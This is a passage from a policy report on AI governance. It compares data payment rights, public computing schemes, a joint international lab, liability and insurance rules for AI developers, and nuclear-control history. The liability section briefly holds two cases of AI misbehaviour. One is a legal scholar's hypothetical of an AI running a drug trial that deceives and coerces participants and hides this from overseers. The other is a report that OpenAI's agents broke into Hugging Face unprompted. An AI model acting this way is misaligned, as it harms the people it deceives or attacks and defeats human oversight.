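China's 2023 rules for public AI services also prohibit developers from infringing copyright in their training data, though American officials doubt that Beijing enforces such rules consistently. Distillation partly supports the developers' argument, because a Chinese company can train on an American model's answers and benefit from licensed text without paying for it. The advantage is small, since the company still needs chips.

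OpenAI and its competitors would save money if courts accepted the China argument, which is a reason to ask for numbers. Judges would learn more from a study of how much worse a frontier model becomes without unlicensed text than from a general warning about losing the race.

### Scores

The first row assumes that developers need licences for training, that owners may refuse, and that fees do not depend on the developer's size. The second covers extending the Google order to other dominant firms, with privacy protections and security checks on recipients. The third covers limits on only the most dangerous kind of new data. Portability has no row because by itself it would score about 0 on all three dangers.

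| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rights for training data | −1 (low confidence) | 0 (medium) | 0 (low) |
| Forced sharing by dominant firms | +1 (medium) | 0 (medium) | 0 (medium) |
| Access limits on the most hazardous new biological data | 0 (medium) | +1 (low) | 0 (low) |

The score for payment rights on concentration of power would rise to 0 if the first large collective licence based its fees on the buyer's revenue and small developers could buy it on the same terms as OpenAI. The score for forced sharing would fall to 0 if, two years after Google began delivering data, the only companies that had used it to win a noticeable share of searches were already leading AI developers. The misuse score for restricting biological data would fall to 0 if a model trained without the restricted data predicted dangerous changes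 in viruses about as well as one trained with it.

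## Does public computing power spread power without feeding the race?

A newcomer with good data still needs thousands of chips to train a competitive model. Governments can supply some of that computing power in four ways:

- They can give researchers free time on a public or donated supercomputer.
- They can subsidise large data centres that companies run, in return for time that small firms can use.
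- They can pay a public body to develop models itself.
- They can share the cost of one international laboratory, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory.

The first three already exist on a small scale.

### What governments now offer

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics computing power, data and models provided by federal agencies, universities and companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (GovExec, 2026). According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, and the National Science Foundation is now spending $35 million over five years to make it permanent. That money pays for a portal, training and support, so the amount of computing power available still depends on what the partners provide.

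California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans, also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud service that would be housed in the University of California if possible. A 14-member group must report on its design by 1 January 2027. But according to the law's text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, the CalCompute part takes effect only once the legislature funds it. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said the group could not yet form.

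The European Union has 19 "AI factories", supercomputing centres with support services. Small AI firms can use them for free and other companies can pay for access, according to the access page of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. The EU also plans up to seven much larger "gigafactories". The EU and national governments will provide up to €10 billion, which officials expect to attract €20 billion in private money, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Industrial consortia will build and run the sites, and governments will buy computing time from them. Bids for the larger gigafactories closed on 3 December and bids for the smaller ones close in February, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

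Britain's AI Research Resource offers free time on supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) let academics and companies request between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) from a pool of 8 million. Sovereign AI, a separate £500 million state fund, offers chosen start-ups up to 1 million chip-hours each.

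India rents out chips instead of building its own supercomputer. Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, reports that more than 38,000 chips are available at about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour each. Fourteen private providers house them in their data centres, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The IndiaAI Mission's official budget is ₹10,372 crore, roughly $1 billion, but it had received only ₹401 crore by February 2026, according to the personal blog veda.ng (2026). One consultant told Singh that leases last at most seven days, which makes longer training runs risky.

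### A small share of private computing

SpaceX's Colossus 2 has grown to about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. The public schemes are far smaller:

| Public site or scheme | Size | Compared with Colossus 2 today |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,444 H100s | 0.4% |
| India's shared chips, if each matched an H100 | 38,231 | 2.6% |
| New British machine, by early 2030 | 20–30 MW | 1.6–2.4% |
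| Spanish-Portuguese gigafactory bid, first stage | 54 MW | 4% |
| French gigafactory bid, fully built | 288,000 H100-equivalents | 20% |

Information on the British plan comes from *Expression of Interest* (2026), in which the technology ministry, DSIT, seeks a host, and information on the gigafactory bids comes from Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Even if its estimate for Colossus 2 is too high by that factor, the new British machine would have less than 4% of Colossus 2's power.

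A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Isambard-AI would need 17 months to complete it using every chip, and Colossus 2 would need about two days. British start-ups asked for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Their more than 200 applications totalled slightly less than one such run.

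Even if Britain meets its target for public computing, it will probably fall further behind the largest private sites. In *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), the UK government promised to expand its public computing twentyfold in five years. The capacity of the largest private site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which would mean growth of about 380-fold over five years. Planned sites suggest a slower pace, doubling about every ten months, but that would still mean growth of about 64-fold.

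The gigafactories are the only public scheme large enough to matter commercially. Seven sites, each the size of the full French bid (200 MW), would total 1.4 GW. That is slightly more than Colossus 2 alone and about 9% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks.

### Who gains power

Public computing on this scale cannot produce many rivals to the largest developers, but it can support people who check their work. Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. The 8 million chip-hours in the British round would keep 114 eight-chip servers running for a year, each able to hold an open model the size of GLM-5.3. NAIRR's aims include interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Outside researchers may find faults that a company has missed or hidden, but they mostly need open weights to do this. A researcher whose computing comes from OpenAI or Nvidia may also hesitate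 to criticise either.

Much of the public money goes to companies that are already strong. A British pilot described in the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) gives about 20 small firms up to £400,000 each in credits to spend with approved cloud providers. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip designers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. Britain is trying to avoid some of this dependence. Of the £750 million for its new machine, £400 million is for new or specialised chips. The government is committing £150 million of that in advance, which could give a young chip designer a large first customer.

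Governments that hand out computing also gain influence over the recipients. The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced free computing for six start-ups, and in return Sovereign AI got the first right to invest in several of them. One of the six, Cosine, builds coding models for defence and other regulated industries. Officials can pause other users' access for "urgent national requirements". In India, 78 of the 190 approved projects were with government entities and 46 with start-ups and small firms, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

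This influence is weaker than the power the US government used in June to take Anthropic's models offline, because a rejected researcher can still rent chips. It also depends on who chooses the recipients. In the British open call, applicants review one another's proposals and officials choose among the strong ones partly by lottery, which leaves less room for favouritism than a fund that picks companies for their strategic relevance. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research company told Singh that first-come, first-served access could favour institutions that already have staff to write proposals.

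*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes the most extreme form of state allocation, a "compute reserve." One or more governments would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips, then sell or lease them at a rate that would speed up or slow down AI progress. The paper warns that this could give the member states, or individual officials, excessive power.

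A public developer gives the state its own model as well as chips. From more than 500 proposals, India's mission chose 12 developers, including BharatGen, which the public university IIT Bombay leads (PIB, the government's press office, lists them). Some of the resulting models beat frontier models on tests in Indian languages, which large companies may neglect. But a government that owns a model can also decide what the model says about the government. Publishing the weights would at least let outsiders inspect the model and run their own copies.

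### Who checks the users?

A public computing facility is a poor place to prepare an attack because users give their names, employers and plans, and the operator can stop a job. British cloud users must accept security rules, and breaking them can lead to prison. Start-ups that get computing through Sovereign AI undergo due diligence.

Other checks are lighter. According to EuroHPC JU, officials take applications for the EU's entry tier in order of arrival and decide on eligibility and technical fit within two working days. A middle tier offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, with approval within four working days. The British open call scores applicants on how they manage ethical questions, but its published criteria do not mention weapons or hazardous biology. Applicants review each other's proposals and may not recognise a dangerous project outside their field.

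Small awards matter most in biology, where specialised models need much less computing than chatbots. The biological threshold in Biden's repealed order, 10^23 FLOP, comes to about 69,000 chip-hours. Two of the EU's middle-tier awards would pass that on chips as fast as an H100, and the largest British award is about 20 times as large. Britain already gives computing time to Prima Mente, which builds models of DNA and gene activity to study brain disease, and to Twig Bio, which uses AI to design microbes for manufacturing. Nothing suggests either company's work is dangerous, but SB 53 exempts narrow biology models like these, so the facility's own review may be the main outside check on them.

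Public computing still adds little risk, because anyone with about $139,000 could rent 69,000 chip-hours commercially at the price assumed earlier. A facility could reduce the risk further by sending any project that trains on virus data to a biosecurity specialist and requiring approval before the project publishes its weights. Public computing also helps defenders, since some British applicants are building cybersecurity tools.

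### Does it feed the race?

The effect of public computing power on great-power racing depends on how it is used. Interpretability research helps everyone who builds AI, including rivals, and gives Beijing little reason for alarm. A programme to develop the strongest national model is meant to give one country an advantage over its rivals, so it gives Beijing more reason for alarm.

Current schemes mix wider access with national competition. The NSF presents NAIRR as a contribution to "American leadership in science and technology", and the new operations centre supports the Genesis Mission, a White House drive to speed up science with AI. The US Energy Department also announced 278 awards worth up to $5 billion for national science and technology challenges. Skinner counts 168 led by universities and 87 led by national laboratories, which include nuclear weapons laboratories. Britain wants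 to be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker", and the EU wants to develop frontier AI on its own soil.

The language is competitive, but the sums are too small to change the balance between the United States and China. European, British and Indian schemes are aimed more at reducing dependence on American companies, a motive the June order strengthened. If these schemes succeeded, they would add developers to the race, which usually makes it more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But public computing power is less than a tenth of private computing power, so this risk is distant.

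### A "CERN for AI"

CERN lets European countries share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could share a very large computing cluster in the same way. They point out that rivals have worked together on such projects. The Soviet Union had cooperation agreements with CERN, and the United States, China and Russia all fund ITER, an experimental fusion reactor.

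The laboratory could rent computing to any large research project, work on public goods such as medicine, study how to keep AI under control, or train frontier models. A safety laboratory would be much like the national schemes, but with more money and members. A frontier laboratory would hold some of the world's most powerful AI. Most of the hopes and fears are about that version.

The hope is that rivals would build trust by raising their contributions in matching steps. Suppose two countries have a million chips each. If each commits 100,000, either could still use 900,000 in a secret project, but if each commits 800,000, at most 200,000 are left for one. Each side then has more reason to believe the other is holding back, and in Katzke and Futerman's game that belief makes restraint worthwhile. Members could also halt the work if one of them raised a serious safety concern.

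The reasoning requires each side to know how many chips the other has, and smuggling and secret factories make that hard. It also weakens with time, because if efficiency triples each year, 200,000 hidden chips could do as much two years from now as 1.8 million do today. The United States also has many more chips than China, so equal contributions would leave it with far more outside the laboratory. If contributions were proportional, it would pay most of the cost of a shared result.

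Sastry and colleagues also say the idea could be one of the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history. In the worst case, an oppressive or illegitimate government captures the laboratory and monopolises the technology. As with a single national project, no rival would remain to expose the abuse. To spread access, they suggest letting customers in all member countries use the models online, letting licensed bodies in each country hold copies, or publishing a model's weights once stronger models exist. Copies in every member country would make it harder for one government to cut off the others, but would also give thieves more places to steal from. They find no widespread agreement on how to govern such a body.

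A newer proposal, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), combines national regulation, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, and an inspection agency and a treaty modelled on the nuclear ones. A small group of allies could settle voting rules and security standards faster than a group that included rivals. But China would have no share in the partnership's work and no view inside it, and a Chinese planner could reasonably see it as a larger American project. The treaty and the inspectors would have to provide all of China's reassurance.

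Speed is another obstacle. ITER's members agreed to build it in 2006, and its 2024 schedule put the start of research in 2034. A laboratory that rented existing data centres could start much sooner, but only if the companies that own them took part.

### Scores

The first row covers national schemes of the size governments now plan, with most of the computing time going to researchers and small firms. The second covers a frontier laboratory that both the United States and China join, with matching contributions and access for all members.

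| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National research access | +1 (low confidence) | 0 (medium) | 0 (medium) |
| Joint international laboratory | −2 to +1 (low) | +1 (low) | +1 (low) |

National access scores +1 on concentration of power because it helps outsiders check the largest developers, not because it takes much of their market. The score would fall to 0 if awards published by the end of 2028 showed that most of the computing time went to government bodies and companies in which the state held an investment option.

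The joint laboratory's score on concentration of power is a range, with control by one government at one end and shared control that no company or country has today at the other. Its misuse score is based on the assumption that a few well-guarded sites are easier to protect than many competing developers, though a successful theft would be worse. Its racing score would fall to 0 if inspectors or satellites found, two years after the laboratory opened, that either country was running a larger training site outside it. An allied laboratory without China would score −1 on racing unless China accepted the inspections that came with it.

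## Does liability make developers careful, and at what cost to smaller ones?

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. Injured people enforce it by suing, so it doesn't need a budget, as subsidised computing does, or an agency, as approving models does. The Trump administration prefers it to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

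### Negligence and strict liability

Most American injury claims rest on negligence. The injured person must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule of thumb, reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a filter would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of $100 billion of harm, which is $10 million in expectation. A developer would be negligent to skip the filter if it cost $5 million but not if it cost $15 million, in which case the victims would bear any loss.

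Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm its AI causes however careful it was. Courts then don't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field, and the developer gains from inventing precautions that nobody yet expects of it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, stresses the second effect. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that nobody knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a duty to follow established practice achieves too little. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* would treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

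Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung want liability mostly to fill gaps until regulators act, and they worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. Weil adds that if AI has benefits developers can't charge for, governments can subsidise those directly instead of letting developers shift their risks onto other people.

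The choice between negligence and strict liability also affects whether a company looks for problems. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, from cases in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that thorough documentation lowers the legal risk for careful developers. But the same records can prove that a company knew of a danger and released the model anyway. Under negligence, a developer that fears what a test might show has some reason not to run it. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it doesn't have that reason to avoid the test.

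The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should make whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply pay for it. A developer can train a model once to refuse to write attack code, which is much cheaper than a million customers each building a filter. But a bank that gives an AI agent its passwords knows which accounts matter, and can withhold the passwords to those accounts at almost no cost. Companies that deal with each other can divide such duties by contract. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out that this fails for third parties, such as the victims of an attack, who never had a contract with the developer.

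### Where bankruptcy ends the incentive

A court cannot collect more than a company has. A 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm costs society $10 million in expectation, but a company with $20 billion in assets faces an expected loss of only $2 million.

| Developer's assets | Developer's expected loss | Share of society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $20,000 | 0.2% |
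| $20 billion | $2 million | 20% |
| $200 billion | $10 million | 100% |

The middle firm would not spend $5 million on the filter, although society would gain $10 million from it. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, one ten times larger would cost the firm no more. The smallest developers have the least to lose, so liability alone restrains them least, and they are the companies that competition policy is meant to encourage.

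### Compulsory insurance

One remedy is to require developers to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could not get insurance or raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy the model. Developers would start paying for the risk when they release a model, and an outsider with money at stake would judge their safeguards.

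American states have long had a similar system for workplace injuries. Under workers' compensation, employers pay for injuries regardless of who was at fault, and most must carry insurance. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that workplace deaths would be almost a third higher without it. But workplace injuries happen often enough for insurers to identify a dangerous employer and raise its premium. Insurers mostly charge small employers a rate based on the industry average, which rewards care much less.

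Insurers have no such record for AI catastrophes. Suppose ten developers operate for ten years without a disaster. If each had a 1% chance of causing one every year, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none, so an insurer could not tell from a clean decade whether the yearly risk was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. For $5 billion of cover, the expected payout is $50 million a year in the first case and $500,000 in the second. A cautious insurer would set its premium closer to the higher figure. A $50 million premium would take a quarter of a developer's annual budget if that budget were $200 million, but only 0.25% if it were $20 billion.

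Insurers have been reluctant to cover AI liability. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million, though others put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3% of the damage from a $100 billion disaster.

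An insurance mandate would not work without liability. LawAI notes that if a gap in the law or a federal override lets companies avoid paying for the harm they cause, insurance premiums no longer reflect the risk.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other proposal is to expand the use of punitive damages, which courts can award on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. Courts would also award them when a small accident shows that an AI system could have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

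In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages.

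The punitive award is 200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times compensation would be constitutional. Nine times compensation here is $90 million, less than 5% of the risk. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike high multiples (although some precedents support them) and that most AI cases would not meet the test of malice or recklessness. Legislatures or state courts could relax that test.

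The deterrent also depends on near misses happening. If the deception had only a 10% chance of coming to light through a small accident, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A company could also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and wants juries to give most weight to accidents whose causes are closely tied to the larger risk. Juries would need expert estimates of a catastrophe's probability, which are unreliable. Regulators need the same estimates before they have evidence from any failure.

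### Proving that a model caused the harm

A plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In misuse cases, this is close to asking about marginal risk. If an attacker could have got the same exploit from three other models, the developer of the model used will argue that its model made no difference. Courts also often decline to hold a defendant responsible for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

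Evidence may also be hard to get. The company holds the records of a closed model's use, so victims need a court order to see them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine may leave no record.

Autonomous agents create another gap in liability because the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. According to Stanciuc, Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone ordering the attack. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays in such cases.

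### The law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm. In 2025 it announced it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive remains, and EU countries must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026. It makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI. Claimants must still show a defect, but judges can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim, for injury and for damage to private property or data. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

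In the United States, the leading suits concern chatbots and their users. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI's app as a product and let a mother's suit proceed over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with the company's chatbot. Character.AI and Google, which was also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI in August 2025 on similar grounds. In December 2025 a Connecticut woman's estate filed a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of the son who killed her. This case comes closer to misuse because the victim was not the user.

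Congress has proposals to extend liability, limit it and override state law:

- The Hawley-Murphy bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Stanciuc describes the developer's duty as setting reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which resembles negligence.
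- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make suits by third parties easier.
- The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers under federal product law for faulty design or missing warnings, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains.
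- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if they published technical details of their systems.
- A draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would put a duty of care on developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) finds that it overrides some state AI rules but lets states offer stronger protection.
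- A House draft that Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

By the end of September, talks had stalled on the Senate bill that would put a duty of care on developers and let officials block models (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are preparing bills that include company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, citing Reuters). American injury law is mostly state law, so a broad federal override with no federal duty in its place could leave victims without a claim.

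States can also adopt a model bill on strict liability, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run. They would be liable for harm that killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, disrupted critical infrastructure or caused over $1 billion in property damage. The bill doesn't require insurance or charge developers for near misses, so it works best for disasters that qualify but that the developer can still afford.

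The model bill also holds every frontier developer in a model's "chain of development" liable for the whole sum, including the developer of a model that someone else distilled. If a Chinese company distilled an American model and a terrorist used the copy, victims might collect everything from the American company, which has assets they can reach. The bill excludes contributors too remote to count as a cause, so a court might not hold the American company liable. The possibility of liability would still give American companies a strong reason to catch distillers.

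### What the Price-Anderson Act did

Congress faced the insurance problem with nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers offered at most $60 million of cover per reactor, while a government study that year estimated that a worst-case accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators bought the private cover and the government promised another $500 million, with total liability for an accident capped at $560 million.

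In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's large reactors must pay up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, the pool comes to $15.8 billion, which together with the site's insurance caps liability at about $16.3 billion. Congress has promised to consider further compensation after a larger accident, but victims have no right to it.

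The arrangement got reactors built and claims paid without a long fight over fault. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The pool has never had to pay, but it gives each operator a financial stake in how its competitors run their plants. Operators set up their own inspection body later that year, but federal regulators tightened their rules at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate.

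A similar cap for AI would weaken deterrence for wealthy developers, where it now works best. With liability capped at $16.3 billion, a developer with $200 billion in assets would face an expected loss of $1.6 million from the example risk instead of $10 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI. Weil rejects it because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not yet how to make advanced AI safe, and concludes that developers should bear the risk of the worst cases. Without a cap, however, insurers may refuse to offer cover, as they did in 1957 for losses above $60 million. A pool that left all of the responsible company's own assets at risk would keep more of the incentive to be careful, but would scare off some investors.

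### Effects on concentration of power

Lawsuits let people outside both the companies and the government force companies to explain themselves, since a victim can sue without an official's agreement. In the 1990s, suits against tobacco companies brought out millions of internal documents that no regulator had obtained. By contrast, the White House's new AI task force warned developers in October of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and repair incidents, according to Eastland. That leaves the penalty to officials' discretion, much as the June letter to Anthropic did.

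Suing takes money, however. LawAI notes that victims bear the harm first and that people who can't afford lawyers may never recover anything.

The effect on small companies depends on whether they train their own models. The Future of Life Institute's bill would exempt small firms that build on someone else's model from the liability it creates, and would void contracts that make them reimburse the developer. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would similarly treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. But a small company that wanted to train a rival frontier model would have to pay the insurance premium.

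Liability can push companies out of a market. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine in the early 1980s raised insurance costs, and by the end of 1984 only one American company still made it. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund to compensate people injured by childhood vaccines, paid for by a tax on each dose. Unlike a minimum insurance requirement, a per-unit fee costs a small producer little because it sells few units.

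Compulsory insurance would also give insurers something like a licensing power. If only three companies wrote these policies and all three refused a developer, the developer would have no administrative appeal and could not release its model unless it found a foreign insurer or raised more capital. Those two options make the insurers' power weaker than the Commerce Department's.

Liability would be hardest on open-weight developers because they can't recall a model or control its use after release. The model bill makes them liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or altered version. Suppose 10,000 people hold a model and each has a one in 100,000 chance of using it to cause $5 billion of harm in those five years. The developer's expected liability is $500 million, and most of those users have paid it nothing. A closed developer whose screening removed 90% of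 that risk would expect to pay $50 million and could recover it from customers. It makes sense to charge developers for the risk they create, but this would push American developers away from open weights while Chinese ones kept publishing them.

Liability would do little about a government's own use of AI. Americans can sue the federal government for negligence, but not under strict liability and not over policy decisions or combat. Companies that build equipment to military specifications have a separate legal defence. After a successful coup, nobody could expect the new rulers to honour a court judgment.

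### Effects on catastrophic misuse

Liability works best when the harm can be traced and the developer can pay for it. If a criminal used a closed model to shut down a hospital chain and caused $500 million of damage, a large developer would bear the whole cost, so it would have good reason to vet customers, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts quickly. Unlike a compute threshold, this incentive also applies to small models.

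The damage from an engineered pandemic would exceed any company's assets and insurance, and the courts might barely function. Liability prevents such harm only if the threat of paying changes behaviour beforehand. An insurer that covered the first $5 billion would still want to check whether the model could help make a pathogen, because even a modest outbreak would use up the policy. These checks could also reduce the risk of the largest disasters.

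Foreign developers mostly escape liability. A state law can claim to cover any model that the state's residents use, but an American court can't easily seize a Chinese company's assets in China. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States and China would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is feasible. A developer might also be held liable when foreign hackers steal its weights, even if it had no realistic way to stop them, which is why Weil accepts a case for direct government help with security.

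### Effects on great-power racing

A liability rule that applies to all American companies makes skipping precautions less profitable for them, and how profitable that is matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model, along with other factors. A company that delays a release for safety still falls behind, but a rival that doesn't delay could owe more in damages.

An American liability rule would not apply to Chinese developers. At the example risk of 1 in 10,000, it would add little to American developers' costs, because the expected harm is $10 million and a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million. If the true risk were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and charging for it would slow American developers considerably. Supporters would say that is the rule's purpose, while people more worried about China would see it as a handicap. A government set on winning might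 then cap AI developers' liability, as Congress did for nuclear power.

Courts also can't hold anyone liable for the race itself. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI rushes to release a dangerous system in response. No court would make Meta pay for the harm OpenAI's system caused. Liability would also largely stop working if governments took over the leading laboratories, which is when racing would be most dangerous.

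### Scores

The first row assumes strict liability, with no cap on damages, for all frontier developers, including those that publish weights. It also assumes compulsory insurance that rises with the dangers found in testing a model. The second row covers ordinary negligence law, which is already in force, so its baseline is a world where Congress had blocked negligence claims against AI developers.

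| Design | Concentration of power | Catastrophic misuse | Great-power racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | −1 (low confidence) | +1 (low) | 0 (low) |
| Ordinary negligence | 0 (low) | 0 (medium) | 0 (medium) |

The misuse score for strict liability would fall to 0 if, two years after a mandate began, insurers charged developers with strong safeguards about as much as those with weak ones. The score for negligence would rise to +1 if an American appeals court held a developer liable for a user's attack on strangers.

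## What does the history of nuclear technology show about the same three dangers?

Most AI policies are too new to judge by their results. Nuclear technology has an eighty-year record, and it is the one earlier case in which governments weighed a monopoly on a weapon, its spread and an arms race together. These correspond roughly to concentration of power, catastrophic misuse and great-power racing. The match is loosest for misuse, because only states have built nuclear weapons so far. The fear was mainly that more governments would get the bomb, and that one of them would use it or lose it to terrorists.

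### International ownership

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, a US State Department committee asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. The same uranium and much of the same machinery can be used for power stations or bombs, so the consultants first looked for an inspection system that would detect a country switching from power to bombs.

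Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, rejected inspection as the main safeguard. A single plant for enriching uranium (concentrating the rare form that bombs need) would take about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists. Few able people would want the job, and inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that used a method unknown to them. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

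In the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a board of consultants proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every mine and plant that could feed a bomb programme. Countries could still do safer work under licence. Inspectors would have a much simpler job, since any nationally run enrichment plant would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would be far ahead. The plan depended on the fact that only uranium can start the chain reaction, and the consultants admitted that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from "clay or iron".

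President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the idea to a new United Nations commission. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech he gave on 14 June, kept the authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries disarm before controls were in place. They would ban atomic bombs, destroy existing ones within three months and punish their own violators.

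The commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and in May 1948 the commission reported that it was deadlocked.

Inspection was one obstacle. Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, recalls in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that the Soviet Union relied on secrecy about its factories' locations to protect them from American bombers. A survey that reassured Washington could also have given the US air force a list of targets.

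Timing was another problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs last. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then walk away. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that Moscow had only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

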